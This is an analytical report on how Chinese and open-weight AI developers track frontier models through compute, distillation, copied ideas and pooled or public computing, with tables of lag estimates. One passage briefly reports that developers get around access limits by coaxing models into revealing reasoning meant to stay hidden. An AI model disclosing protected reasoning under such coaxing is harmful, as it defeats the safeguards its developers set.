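| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | Perhaps 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $25–116 million |

The compute figure for V4 is based on the 33 trillion training tokens that DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives the size of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The compute figure for K3 is a guess that assumes Moonshot used as much training text as DeepSeek did.

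If these numbers are roughly right, V4 took about a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute. Kimi K2.5 took even less, and it scored 148 on Epoch AI's combined index, against 147 for Grok 4, which xAI had released six months earlier. Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was inefficient for its size, so OpenAI's GPT-5 is a fairer comparison. It scored 150 and took about 11 times K2.5's compute.

The two newest models from these companies didn't need new pretraining. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026, used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October, is K3 with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4%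 for Claude Opus 5.5. These gains can be expensive, and the table doesn't include them.

K3.1 Pro also did well in independent tests. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, behind Opus 5.5 with 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, all with 53. No open-weight model had come so close to the top of that ranking before.

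Small open models still lag in expert science. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) has 375 billion parameters and uses 23 billion for each token. It beats one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a test of using software tools, but does much worse than the leading closed models on research-level physics and other expert science. K3 had a similar weakness on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it trailed a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2.

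### Borrowing ideas

Chinese companies copy freely from each other because they publish so much. Moonshot's K3 uses a version of MLA, the attention design that DeepSeek invented, in 24 of its 93 layers. DeepSeek in turn trained V4 with Muon, a method for adjusting a network's parameters. An independent group published Muon in 2024, and Moonshot then tested it on large models.

Copying an idea often takes real work. V4 also uses hyper-connections, which widen the channel carrying information from one layer to the next. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many of them. It solved this by restricting the table of numbers that mixes the signals, so that no number is negative and every row and column adds up to 1. The layers can then average signals but not amplify them. A company without the compute to train large test models might never have noticed the problem.

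All of this is public, so the leading American companies can use it too. The ideas they keep private are harder to get, though some get out when employees change jobs or companies release new products. Epoch AI has heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of o1's announcement, which would make one of the richest companies the fastest to copy it.

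Economists have tried to measure how much firms gain from each other's research. In one study that Epoch AI cites, a firm's market value rose by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology increased their research spending by 10%. Market value isn't a measure of AI capability, but an effect of that size would hardly make up for having only a tenth of the compute.

Followers may save money in other ways. *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast by Lambert and Brand, two close observers of open models, describes Chinese research teams of 200 or 300 people who concentrate on making one model good. An engineer at Moonshot told Lambert that it helps to be catching up instead of pushing the frontier. These companies also have far fewer customers to serve, so they can use a larger share of their chips for research. If the leader has ten times as many chips but uses only half of them for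 research, while the follower uses 80%, the leader has about six times as much research compute.

Lambert now suspects that Chinese companies get more out of each dollar, but he isn't sure why. Their compute may also have grown faster than official figures suggest. He and Brand think that Chinese developers have recently gained access to many more chips through smuggling, data centres in countries such as Malaysia, and domestic production. If they are right, some of the progress that looks like the result of clever copying came from having more chips.

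### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation gives a follower some of the leader's results without the leader's methods. In its original form, a small "student" model learns to match all the probabilities that a "teacher" gives to the next token:

Error = Σ T(v) · ln( T(v) / S(v) )

The sum runs over every possible token v. T(v) is the teacher's probability for that token and S(v) is the student's, and the error is zero when they agree on every token. Suppose the teacher gives "doctor" 60%, "nurse" 30% and "surgeon" 10%. Ordinary text has only one of those words in that position, so the student learns more from the teacher's probabilities than from the text.

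A rival usually can't see these probabilities. It can only ask the teacher many questions and train its own model on the written answers. People also call this distillation. The answers are most useful when they include the teacher's reasoning, because the student can then imitate the steps as well as the conclusion.

DeepSeek showed how well this works with R1. It used R1 to generate about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, and trained several smaller models on them, including four from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. AIME is a contest for elite high-school students, MATH is a set of mostly easier competition problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. The last column gives the cost of one pass through the examples at Denain and Wu's prices.

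| Model | Parameters used for each token | AIME | MATH | GPQA | Cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | $920–$4,300 |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | $400–$1,900 |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | $200–$940 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | $43–$200 |

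The smallest student kept 86% of the teacher's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME, so an easy test can miss most of what a student has failed to learn. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher had the same broad range of abilities.

A small team can easily afford these prices. But Alibaba had already pretrained the 32-billion-parameter model on about 18 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek used for V3. Distillation replaced only the expensive work of teaching the model to reason.

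Epoch AI judges that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it, but the evidence is patchy. Models distilled from R1 needed several times less pretraining compute than ordinary models with the same score on GPQA, and at least hundreds of times less on MATH. The difference mostly shows how much the answer depends on the test. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one of the reasons. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time.

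If distillation makes the follower's compute four times as effective, a tenfold gap shrinks to 2.5-fold. Under the scaling law from earlier sections, the follower would then have about 15% more reducible loss than the leader, instead of 43%. The comparison is loose because distillation mostly helps after pretraining, but it gives a sense of how much a "several-fold" saving helps.

Distilled models also tend to do better on popular tests than in general use, and OpenAI's mini models are noticeably worse at recalling facts. A follower also can't distil a model it can't access.

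### Does reinforcement learning make distillation less useful?

Lambert thinks distillation matters less each year. A company can use answers from Claude or GPT to give its model a good start in some area, but most of the improvement now comes from reinforcement learning. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues that distillation is becoming more important. A strong model can grade a weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning, so a follower could benefit from it at that stage too.

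Lambert replies that one large run can involve 20 to 40 million attempts, and that grading them all with a leading model would be extremely expensive and slow. The expense may be less of an obstacle than he suggests. If each of 30 million attempts were 50,000 tokens long, Claude Opus 5.5, at twice the price of K3.1 Pro, could read them all once for about $6 million, which Moonshot could probably pay. The delay is a better objection, because the training chips would sit idle while waiting for grades.

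The strongest model also isn't always the best one to copy from. Researchers have repeatedly used newer models to try to build better open collections of reasoning examples, but according to Lambert the best collection still comes from QwQ-32B, which is old by the field's standards. Nobody has a good explanation for this. Lambert and Brand add that if distillation alone were enough, any company could catch up with GLM or K3 by downloading it and training on its answers, which hasn't happened.

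### Accusations and closed doors

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek training on its models' outputs, which its terms forbid. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax alone allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At about 10,000 tokens each, that comes to 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. Buying that much output from Opus 5.5 today would cost about $2 million. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

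When *Nature* reviewed DeepSeek's paper on R1, the company denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. But it acknowledged that V3's training data came from the web, which contains a lot of text written by other companies' models.

Circumstantial evidence of copying is hard to interpret. Some analysts compare the words and phrases that different companies' models use unusually often. DeepSeek's models seem to have changed from resembling OpenAI's to resembling Google's. This could mean that DeepSeek started training on text from Google's models instead of OpenAI's, or that the text on the web had changed. Epoch AI has also heard suggestions that Anthropic may have trained its models on text from DeepSeek's.

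The copying that Anthropic alleges would be extensive enough to improve a model noticeably, but we can't tell from its scale how much of K3's ability came from Claude. Moonshot clearly did a great deal of its own engineering.

American companies have made copying harder. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users from the start, partly to protect its advantage, and in 2024 it blocked users in China from accessing its models. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they are based. Lambert says Chinese developers get around such barriers by getting the models to output reasoning that is meant to stay hidden.

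Withholding a model altogether works better, because a rival can't copy answers it never sees. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at hacking. Brand expects leading companies to hold back more models like this, particularly in cybersecurity and biology. They do so mainly for safety.

Chinese companies have started to take similar precautions with their own models. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights to finish safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Moonshot removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training before it released the weights (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). The weights came out in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

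### How far behind are they?

A model can lead in one skill and trail badly in another, so the best estimates of overall ability combine many tests. K3's release in July drew some excited headlines. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites.

Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which grew out of the work by Ho, Denain and colleagues on combining tests. It assumes that a model's score on a test follows an S-shaped curve:

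Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and s sets how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model with C equal to D should score 50%. Fitting the curve to all the scores at once puts every model's capability on the same scale, even if some models lack scores on some tests.

The lag is then the difference between release dates. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 used early results to estimate K3's score at about 155.5. That placed K3 between GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI had released 5.3 months earlier, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released 4.4 months earlier, so it was about five months behind.

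The table lists this alongside results from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026).

| Date | Comparison | Measured by | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models | Epoch AI | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| October 2025 | Best open-weight and best closed models | Epoch AI | About 3 |
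| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and American models | CAISI | About 8 |
| May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | Epoch AI | 4 |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models, cyber skills | AISI | 4 to 7 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models | scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, checking furniture assembly from photographs | Epoch AI | About 7 |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber skills | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 |

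Epoch AI's figures for Chinese and open-weight models differ partly because some open-weight models are American. The four-month gap in May was about 8 points on Epoch's index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The testers used different tests and compared different models, so the table doesn't show a clear trend.

The choice of tests can change the estimated lag by months. Using Artificial Analysis's ranking instead of Epoch AI's index, scaling01 calculates that K3 was only about a month and a half behind. Agent tasks and fairly short coding problems, which Chinese companies have worked on hardest, make up 58% of that ranking.

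### Longer lags on private tests

Estimates of how far V4 trails the best models depend on who does the testing. DeepSeek reports a gap of three to six months in reasoning. CAISI calculated a gap of two months from DeepSeek's published scores, but eight months from its own tests. Some of CAISI's results explain the difference.

| Test | Can developers see the questions? | DeepSeek V4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
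|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics contest) | Yes | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (grid puzzles) | Not this set | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |

V4 keeps up on the public tests but falls well behind on the hidden ones. Public tests, unlike hidden ones, let a developer train on the questions themselves, sometimes by accident because copies are all over the web, or on very similar problems.

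But the hidden tests are also harder, and the public ones leave little room for a better model to score higher. On a set of difficult hacking challenges that CAISI doesn't count among its hidden tests, V4 scored an estimated 32%, Opus 4.6 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. So some of the difference probably comes from the tests' difficulty rather than their secrecy. Private testers also often run open models on outside servers to protect their questions, and a badly configured server can lower the scores.

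The lag in cyber skills is longest on tasks with many steps. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that AISI found GLM-5.2 closest to Opus 4.6, a model 4.3 months older, on 70 narrow tests. On simulated attacks against whole networks, AISI found it closer to Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the best American models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, the best models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 never did. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so the public versions would have been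 less helpful to an attacker.

According to The Decoder, these results support the accusation of distillation. If Claude refuses to help with hacking, a model trained on its answers would learn little about hacking. That is possible, but K3's developers may also have spent less effort on cyber skills, or lacked the compute for such long tasks.

### One lag, two explanations

Chinese and open-weight models have stayed several months behind the leading models for years. One explanation for the steady gap is that their developers have always had a similar fraction of the leaders' compute. Another is that these developers would fall further and further behind using only their own compute, but can copy each new American model.

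If both sides' effective compute grows at the same rate, the lag is:

Lag in years = ln(G / K) / ln(g)

G is the gap in compute, K is the factor by which copying multiplies the follower's effective compute, and g is the factor by which effective compute grows each year. The convergence model used 14 for g. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, and training compute grows fivefold a year, g would be 50.

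| Follower's situation | Lag if g is 14 | Lag if g is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold gap, no copying | 10.5 months | 7.1 months |
| Tenfold gap, copying worth a factor of 3 | 5.5 months | 3.7 months |
| Threefold gap, no copying | 5.0 months | 3.4 months |

The last two rows are almost the same, so we can't tell from the lag whether a company is copying a lot or has more chips than outsiders think. If progress is fast enough, a tenfold compute gap with no copying gives a lag of seven months, the average for Chinese models since 2023. If progress is slower, a four-month lag would imply that something makes up for roughly a factor of four in compute. Distillation could account for that, but so could more efficient research or a greater focus on the skills that tests measure.

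Epoch AI leans towards the first explanation. It guesses, with low confidence, that the overall gap in compute hasn't changed much, though the gap in training compute has grown somewhat. It also expects American data-centre construction and chip export limits to keep Chinese companies from closing the gap in the next two or three years. Tang Jie, who founded Z.ai, has said the gap in capability may be widening.

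Better data could settle the question. Total compute by company and year would show whether G has been steady, but the totals would have to include experiments and reinforcement learning, and few companies publish those figures. A developer could also test the effect of copying directly by training the same model twice, once with a leading model's answers and once without. Brand doubts that any Chinese company will publish such a comparison, since the company would have to explain how it got the answers. University researchers could run a small version using an open-weight model as the teacher.

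Restrictions on access provide a rougher test. If copying keeps followers close, they should fall behind within months, specifically in the skills leaders stop selling, and recover when a similar model goes on sale. If compute is what matters, closing access should make little difference. The long lag in cyber skills fits the copying explanation, but followers were already further behind in this area before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. AISI's internal tests found a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

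### Models that outsiders can't test

Most of these comparisons count from a model's public release, but the best model in the world may not be public. From 24 February 2026, Anthropic's employees could use a version of Mythos Preview, but the public got nothing similar until Fable 5 in June. scaling01 converts Anthropic's own measurements into a score of about 161 for Mythos Preview, against 160 for Fable 5. Anthropic may therefore have had this level of capability about three and a half months before the date a public comparison would use. The February version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic later described, so three and a half months is close to an upper limit.

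Forecasting when followers will match the best model that outsiders know about avoids some of the problem. Based on the trend in Chinese models, scaling01 expects one to reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. The trends for Moonshot and Z.ai on their own suggest about nine months. These forecasts are uncertain, but the lags they predict are roughly twice as long as K3's measured lag.

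Chinese companies have unreleased models too, and American ones may simply spend longer on safety tests, which scaling01 thinks could add a month.

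## Can small developers pool or share computers?

Universities and small teams each own few advanced chips, but there are thousands of such groups. They could link their machines over the internet to train one large model together, or apply for time on a supercomputer that a government or donor pays for. People have built language models both ways. The largest pooled run used less compute than a university can rent for a few million dollars, and the best-supported academic projects have used several times as much.

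### Why training chips sit side by side

In ordinary training, many chips hold copies of the same model, and each copy processes a different part of the current batch of text. Each copy produces a gradient, which is a list with one small correction for every parameter. The chips average their gradients and apply the result, so no copy can start a new step until all of them have finished the last one. They do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

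*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) explains that links between chips inside one machine carry hundreds of gigabytes a second, and links between machines in a data centre carry tens. An internet connection is hundreds of times slower, and each message takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds instead of a few microseconds. Ordinary training software also stops when a machine drops out, and volunteers can switch their computers off whenever they like. Even on hardware that Meta controlled, its largest Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days.

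Take a model with 10 billion parameters. At 32 bits per parameter, its gradient comes to 40 gigabytes. At each step, a site has to send that much and receive that much. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives 60 megabits a second as a typical home upload speed, and using that speed in both directions gives:

Time = 2 × 10¹⁰ × 32 / (6 × 10⁷) ≈ 10,700 seconds

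That is three hours of waiting per step. The company Prime Intellect trained a model of this size, INTELLECT-1, over the internet in 2024, and each step needed only about 23 seconds of calculation. At these rates, 100,000 steps would take 26 days of calculation and 34 years of waiting.

### Exchanging updates less often

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google DeepMind, let the sites work alone for most of the time:

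1. Every site starts with the same model, w.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own text for H steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site calculates its update, w − w_site, which records how far its copy has moved.
4. The sites average their updates and change the shared model: w_new = w − α · (average update).
5. Every site switches to w_new and repeats the process.

If α is 1, the new model is the average of the sites' models. DiLoCo also adds momentum, so the shared model keeps moving partly in the direction of earlier rounds. With eight sites, DiLoCo performed as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

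The table below shows the same 10-billion-parameter model with an exchange every 500 steps. In the last row, each number is also rounded to 4 bits, which other researchers have since tried.

| What the sites exchange | Exchanges | Time for each | Total waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit numbers, every step | 100,000 | 3 hours | 34 years |
| 32-bit numbers, every 500 steps | 200 | 3 hours | 25 days |
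| 4-bit numbers, every 500 steps | 200 | 22 minutes | 3 days |

A newer method, SparseLoCo, compresses updates much further. For every 4,096 numbers in an update, a site sends only the 64 largest. Each needs 2 bits for a rough value and 12 bits for its position, so the site sends 896 bits instead of 131,072, or 146 times fewer. The site also stores what it left out and adds most of it to the next update, so small corrections are eventually sent.

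Training at separate sites takes more compute because the copies of the model drift in different directions. Based on experiments in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that a run split across eight sites needs about 1.5 times as much compute as a run at one site to get the same result. If every further eightfold increase in sites multiplies the compute needed by another 1.5, a run with 10,000 sites would need about six times as much as a run at one site.

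By that rule, if ten universities each pooled one identical cluster, they would get the equivalent of about 6.4 clusters. Under the scaling law from earlier sections, their shared model would have about 25% less reducible loss than a model any of them could train alone. They would also have to agree on a single model and give up the ten separate experiments they could have run instead.

DiLoCo requires every site to have enough memory for the whole model, which rules out most home computers. Pluralis Research, the company behind Agora, instead splits the model into stages, and each computer holds only one. The computers pass intermediate results from one stage to the next, compressed about a hundredfold. Computers with the same stage keep their copies roughly in sync by averaging a small fraction of their parameters in the background. Larger models suit this design because doubling a model's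 width doubles the size of the messages but quadruples the calculation.

### What pooled runs have produced

The next table compares the main pooled runs with Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained without pooling. MMLU is the multiple-choice test from earlier sections, where random guessing scores 25%. The costs are what the same compute would cost to rent at Denain and Wu's prices.

| Run | Year | Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Rental cost | MMLU |
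|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | $72,000–$340,000 | 32.7% |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | $350,000–$1.6 million | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | $570,000–$2.7 million | 67.1% |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | $31,000–$145,000 | |
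| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP | $1.0–4.7 million | 65.6% |

The test scores come from *Covenant-72B* by Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026). Their company, Covenant AI, trained its model through a network called Templar. Consilience is a Nous Research project, and its score is for a checkpoint from the first run.

Covenant-72B is the first pooled model to do about as well as an ordinary one of its size, and it used little more than half of Llama 2's compute. This is partly because its developers had better data, a filtered web collection that didn't exist in 2023. But the model is weak by current standards. Its chat version scored 26% on the MATH test, while the smallest model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84%. The testing conditions differed, but that can't explain such a large gap. Clark writes in *ImportAI 449* that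 people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024.

The participants weren't hobbyists either, since each site needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. About 17 sites contributed to an average round. The sites trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were busy about 94% of the time, compared with 82% for INTELLECT-1.

Lidin and colleagues report that upload speeds stayed below 110 megabits a second per node. But at that speed, a compressed update for a model this size, about 2 gigabytes, would take well over two minutes to upload. The 70 seconds would be possible if the limit applied to each of a site's eight chips. In that case, the sites had much faster connections than most homes.

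Pluralis-8B came closer to ordinary people sharing their computers. Over 40 days, 330 computers contributed, most of them with consumer graphics cards. They joined 669 times and left 607 times. For each unit of available computing power, the run processed 63% as much text as a data centre would have. In smaller tests, the training method also worked when some machines were ten times faster than others. But contributors needed a connection of 200 megabits a second, more than three times the typical upload speed in the example above.

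Strangers can also cheat. Covenant AI's system, Gauntlet, tests updates on a small sample of text to see whether they reduce the loss. It also gives a negative score to any site whose update helps more on other text than on the text Gauntlet assigned to it, because that site has probably copied someone else's work. Pluralis instead has a central service that checks each computer's memory, connection and software before letting it join.

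Both projects therefore rely on some central authority, which can cause disputes. Gauntlet runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for contributing computing power. Covenant AI later left Bittensor, and its founder, Sam Dare, said the promise that no single entity controls the network was "a lie", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*.

### Sharing only the reinforcement learning

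Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across distant computers than pretraining. Most of the work is having the model attempt problems, and each attempt is independent. A distant computer can download the current model, generate attempts and send back the text. Its copy of the model can be a few steps out of date without much harm. Only the computers that adjust the parameters need to work closely together.

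Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2, with more than 800 machines. The machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that did the training. But the project started with QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had already pretrained, so volunteers contributed only to the last stage. Epoch AI therefore lists INTELLECT-2 separately from pooled pretraining runs. The method is useful to a small developer that starts from an open-weight model, but INTELLECT-2 provides little evidence about whether volunteers could build such a model from scratch.

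Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, in a larger run on a centralised cluster. It also sells computing power and training tools to more than 6,000 customers, and in July it announced $130 million of new funding from investors including Nvidia, according to Silicon Valley Daily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026).

### How large could pooled runs become?

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest pooled runs used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier runs. Pooled runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, and frontier runs about fivefold. If both trends continued, the time to catch up would be:

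Years = ln(1,000) / ln(20/5) ≈ 5

Epoch AI itself puts the figure at five and a half years and doubts that pooled runs will catch up this decade. Results from 2026 support that doubt. Epoch AI put the largest runs of 2025 and earlier at up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so another 20-fold increase would have meant a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP this year. Covenant-72B didn't exceed the old range, and Pluralis-8B was much smaller. Growth from such a small base was always likely to slow, though one slow year doesn't show that the trend has ended.

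Pluralis Research's *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that slow connections are not a fundamental barrier to pooling computers. Epoch AI largely agrees, and calculates that stronger compression alone could have let the method used to train INTELLECT-1 handle a run with 64 times as much compute. Finding enough chips is harder than overcoming slow connections.

The largest precedent is Folding@home, a project in which volunteers simulate proteins on their own computers, which peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A hundred days at that speed would give 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, around the scale of GPT-4's training. Bitcoin's network is much bigger, with equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, several times larger than Grok 4's. Epoch AI concludes that today's pooled networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold.

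But Bitcoin grew that large because it pays people, and a training project that pays for chips has to compete with everyone else who wants them. Demand for good AI chips is growing faster than supply, so they rarely sit idle. At 63% efficiency, a pooled chip also has to cost at least 37% less than one in a data centre to be worth using. Old chips, home graphics cards, and university clusters at night or during holidays might be that cheap.

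Large firms can use these methods too. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that the same advances help cloud companies join distant data centres and help communities train over the internet. Firms are interested because few places can supply several gigawatts to one site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects companies to build bigger single sites first. According to the absorption argument, a method that everyone adopts leaves the compute gap as wide as before. Universities could still benefit, because they could jointly train models that none of them could afford alone.

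Pooled training also makes regulation harder, because the computers aren't all in one building that officials can inspect. This problem is still some way off, since Covenant-72B used only about half the compute allowed under the proposed international cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Time on public supercomputers

Governments own machines much larger than any volunteer network. Britain's Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, and JUPITER in Germany has about 24,000. EuroHPC, the European supercomputing programme that helped pay for JUPITER, gives start-ups and small firms free computing time. In 2025 its fast-track scheme offered up to 50,000 chip-hours per project. The European Union has announced plans for "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each.

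The table shows how much training each could do, assuming the chips are as fast as an H100 and achieve Denain and Wu's 15–35% utilisation. For the machines, it assumes that one project has every chip for three months.

| Resource | Training compute | Share of Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC fast-track grant | 3–6 × 10²² FLOP | About 0.01% |
| Isambard-AI | 0.6–1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1–3% |
| JUPITER | 3–6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6–13% |
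| One planned gigafactory | 1–3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 23–54% |

A fast-track grant would cover a training run about the size of the one for INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect and its partners trained on up to 112 chips. That is plenty to adapt an existing model or train a specialised one. A run on the whole of JUPITER would be bigger than the pretraining of DeepSeek V4, but no project is likely to get the whole machine for long enough, because climate scientists, physicists and other AI groups need it too.

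Other governments buy access to chips instead of building one large machine. By late 2025, India's national AI programme had gathered more than 38,000 chips from private suppliers and was offering them to researchers and start-ups for less than a dollar an hour, around half the lowest price in Denain and Wu's range. This makes experiments much cheaper, but the programme has far less computing power than OpenAI, which was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s by then.

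The US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million in 2025 to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, to develop open models for science. OpenAI plans to spend that much on compute about every 27 hours this year.

### What fully open projects have built

A few groups publish their training data, code and intermediate checkpoints as well as the finished parameters, so others can check or repeat the work. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 and the Swiss model Apertus were both released this way. Marin, which David Hall and Percy Liang started at Stanford University in 2024, also publishes its experiments while they are running. The non-profit Open Athena now employs Marin's engineers.

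| Model | Date | Pretraining compute | Rental cost | Share of Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $8–35 million | 1/80 |
| Olmo 3 32B | November 2025 | About 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.4–6.5 million | 1/430 |
| Marin Snowball | October 2026 | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP | $140,000–$670,000 | 1/4,200 |
| Marin 535B | Pretraining ended November 2026 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $3–14 million | 1/200 |

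On the Apertus developers' own set of general language tests, their model scored about the same as Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had trained on a similar amount of text and released 14 months earlier. Olmo 3 beat open models of its size that were trained on far more text. Marin's Snowball has 67 billion parameters and uses 2 billion for each token. In *Post-Training in the Open*, Feuer (2026) estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size.

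Marin 535B is the team's largest model so far. It has 535 billion parameters, uses 23 billion for each token, and trained on 18 trillion tokens. Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026) says the original plan was to use 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than the estimate in the table. The run used 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) says that computing on this scale is out of reach for most academic laboratories and even most companies.

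Borrowed chips also limit what a team can try. Marin received its chips in July and wanted the best possible model by December. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes a schedule of about 25 days for preparation, 80 for training and 15 in reserve. Every week the team had to decide whether to keep making the software faster or start training immediately. It stayed close to designs it had already tested, because a failed run would have used up its time on the chips.

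While preparing, the team found problems that might have ruined a longer run. In about one run in ten, a calculation error made part of the model collapse roughly once every 10,000 steps. In another test, raising one learning rate by only 20% caused growing spikes in the gradients. Before starting, the team also published a forecast of the final loss. Two earlier models had finished within 1% of their forecasts, which suggests that a small group can train large models reliably if it gets the hardware. Marin had one full-time employee when it joined Open Athena and ten a year later (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*).

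Compute for a single large run isn't the main difference between these projects and the best open-weight models. Apertus took slightly more pretraining compute than Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which matched Grok 4. One difference is that K2.5 is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, while Apertus uses all of them. Marin also switched to a mixture of experts, which made its training 3.6 times faster in practice, so academic teams can use this method too.

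Moonshot also does far more reinforcement learning, which is harder for an open project to copy. Feuer reports that very little good public data exists for it and that the free software is immature. Other new laboratories buy private datasets and hire large engineering teams. A grant of computing time covers neither, so a government that wants its universities to build strong general-purpose models would have to fund data and engineers as well as chips.

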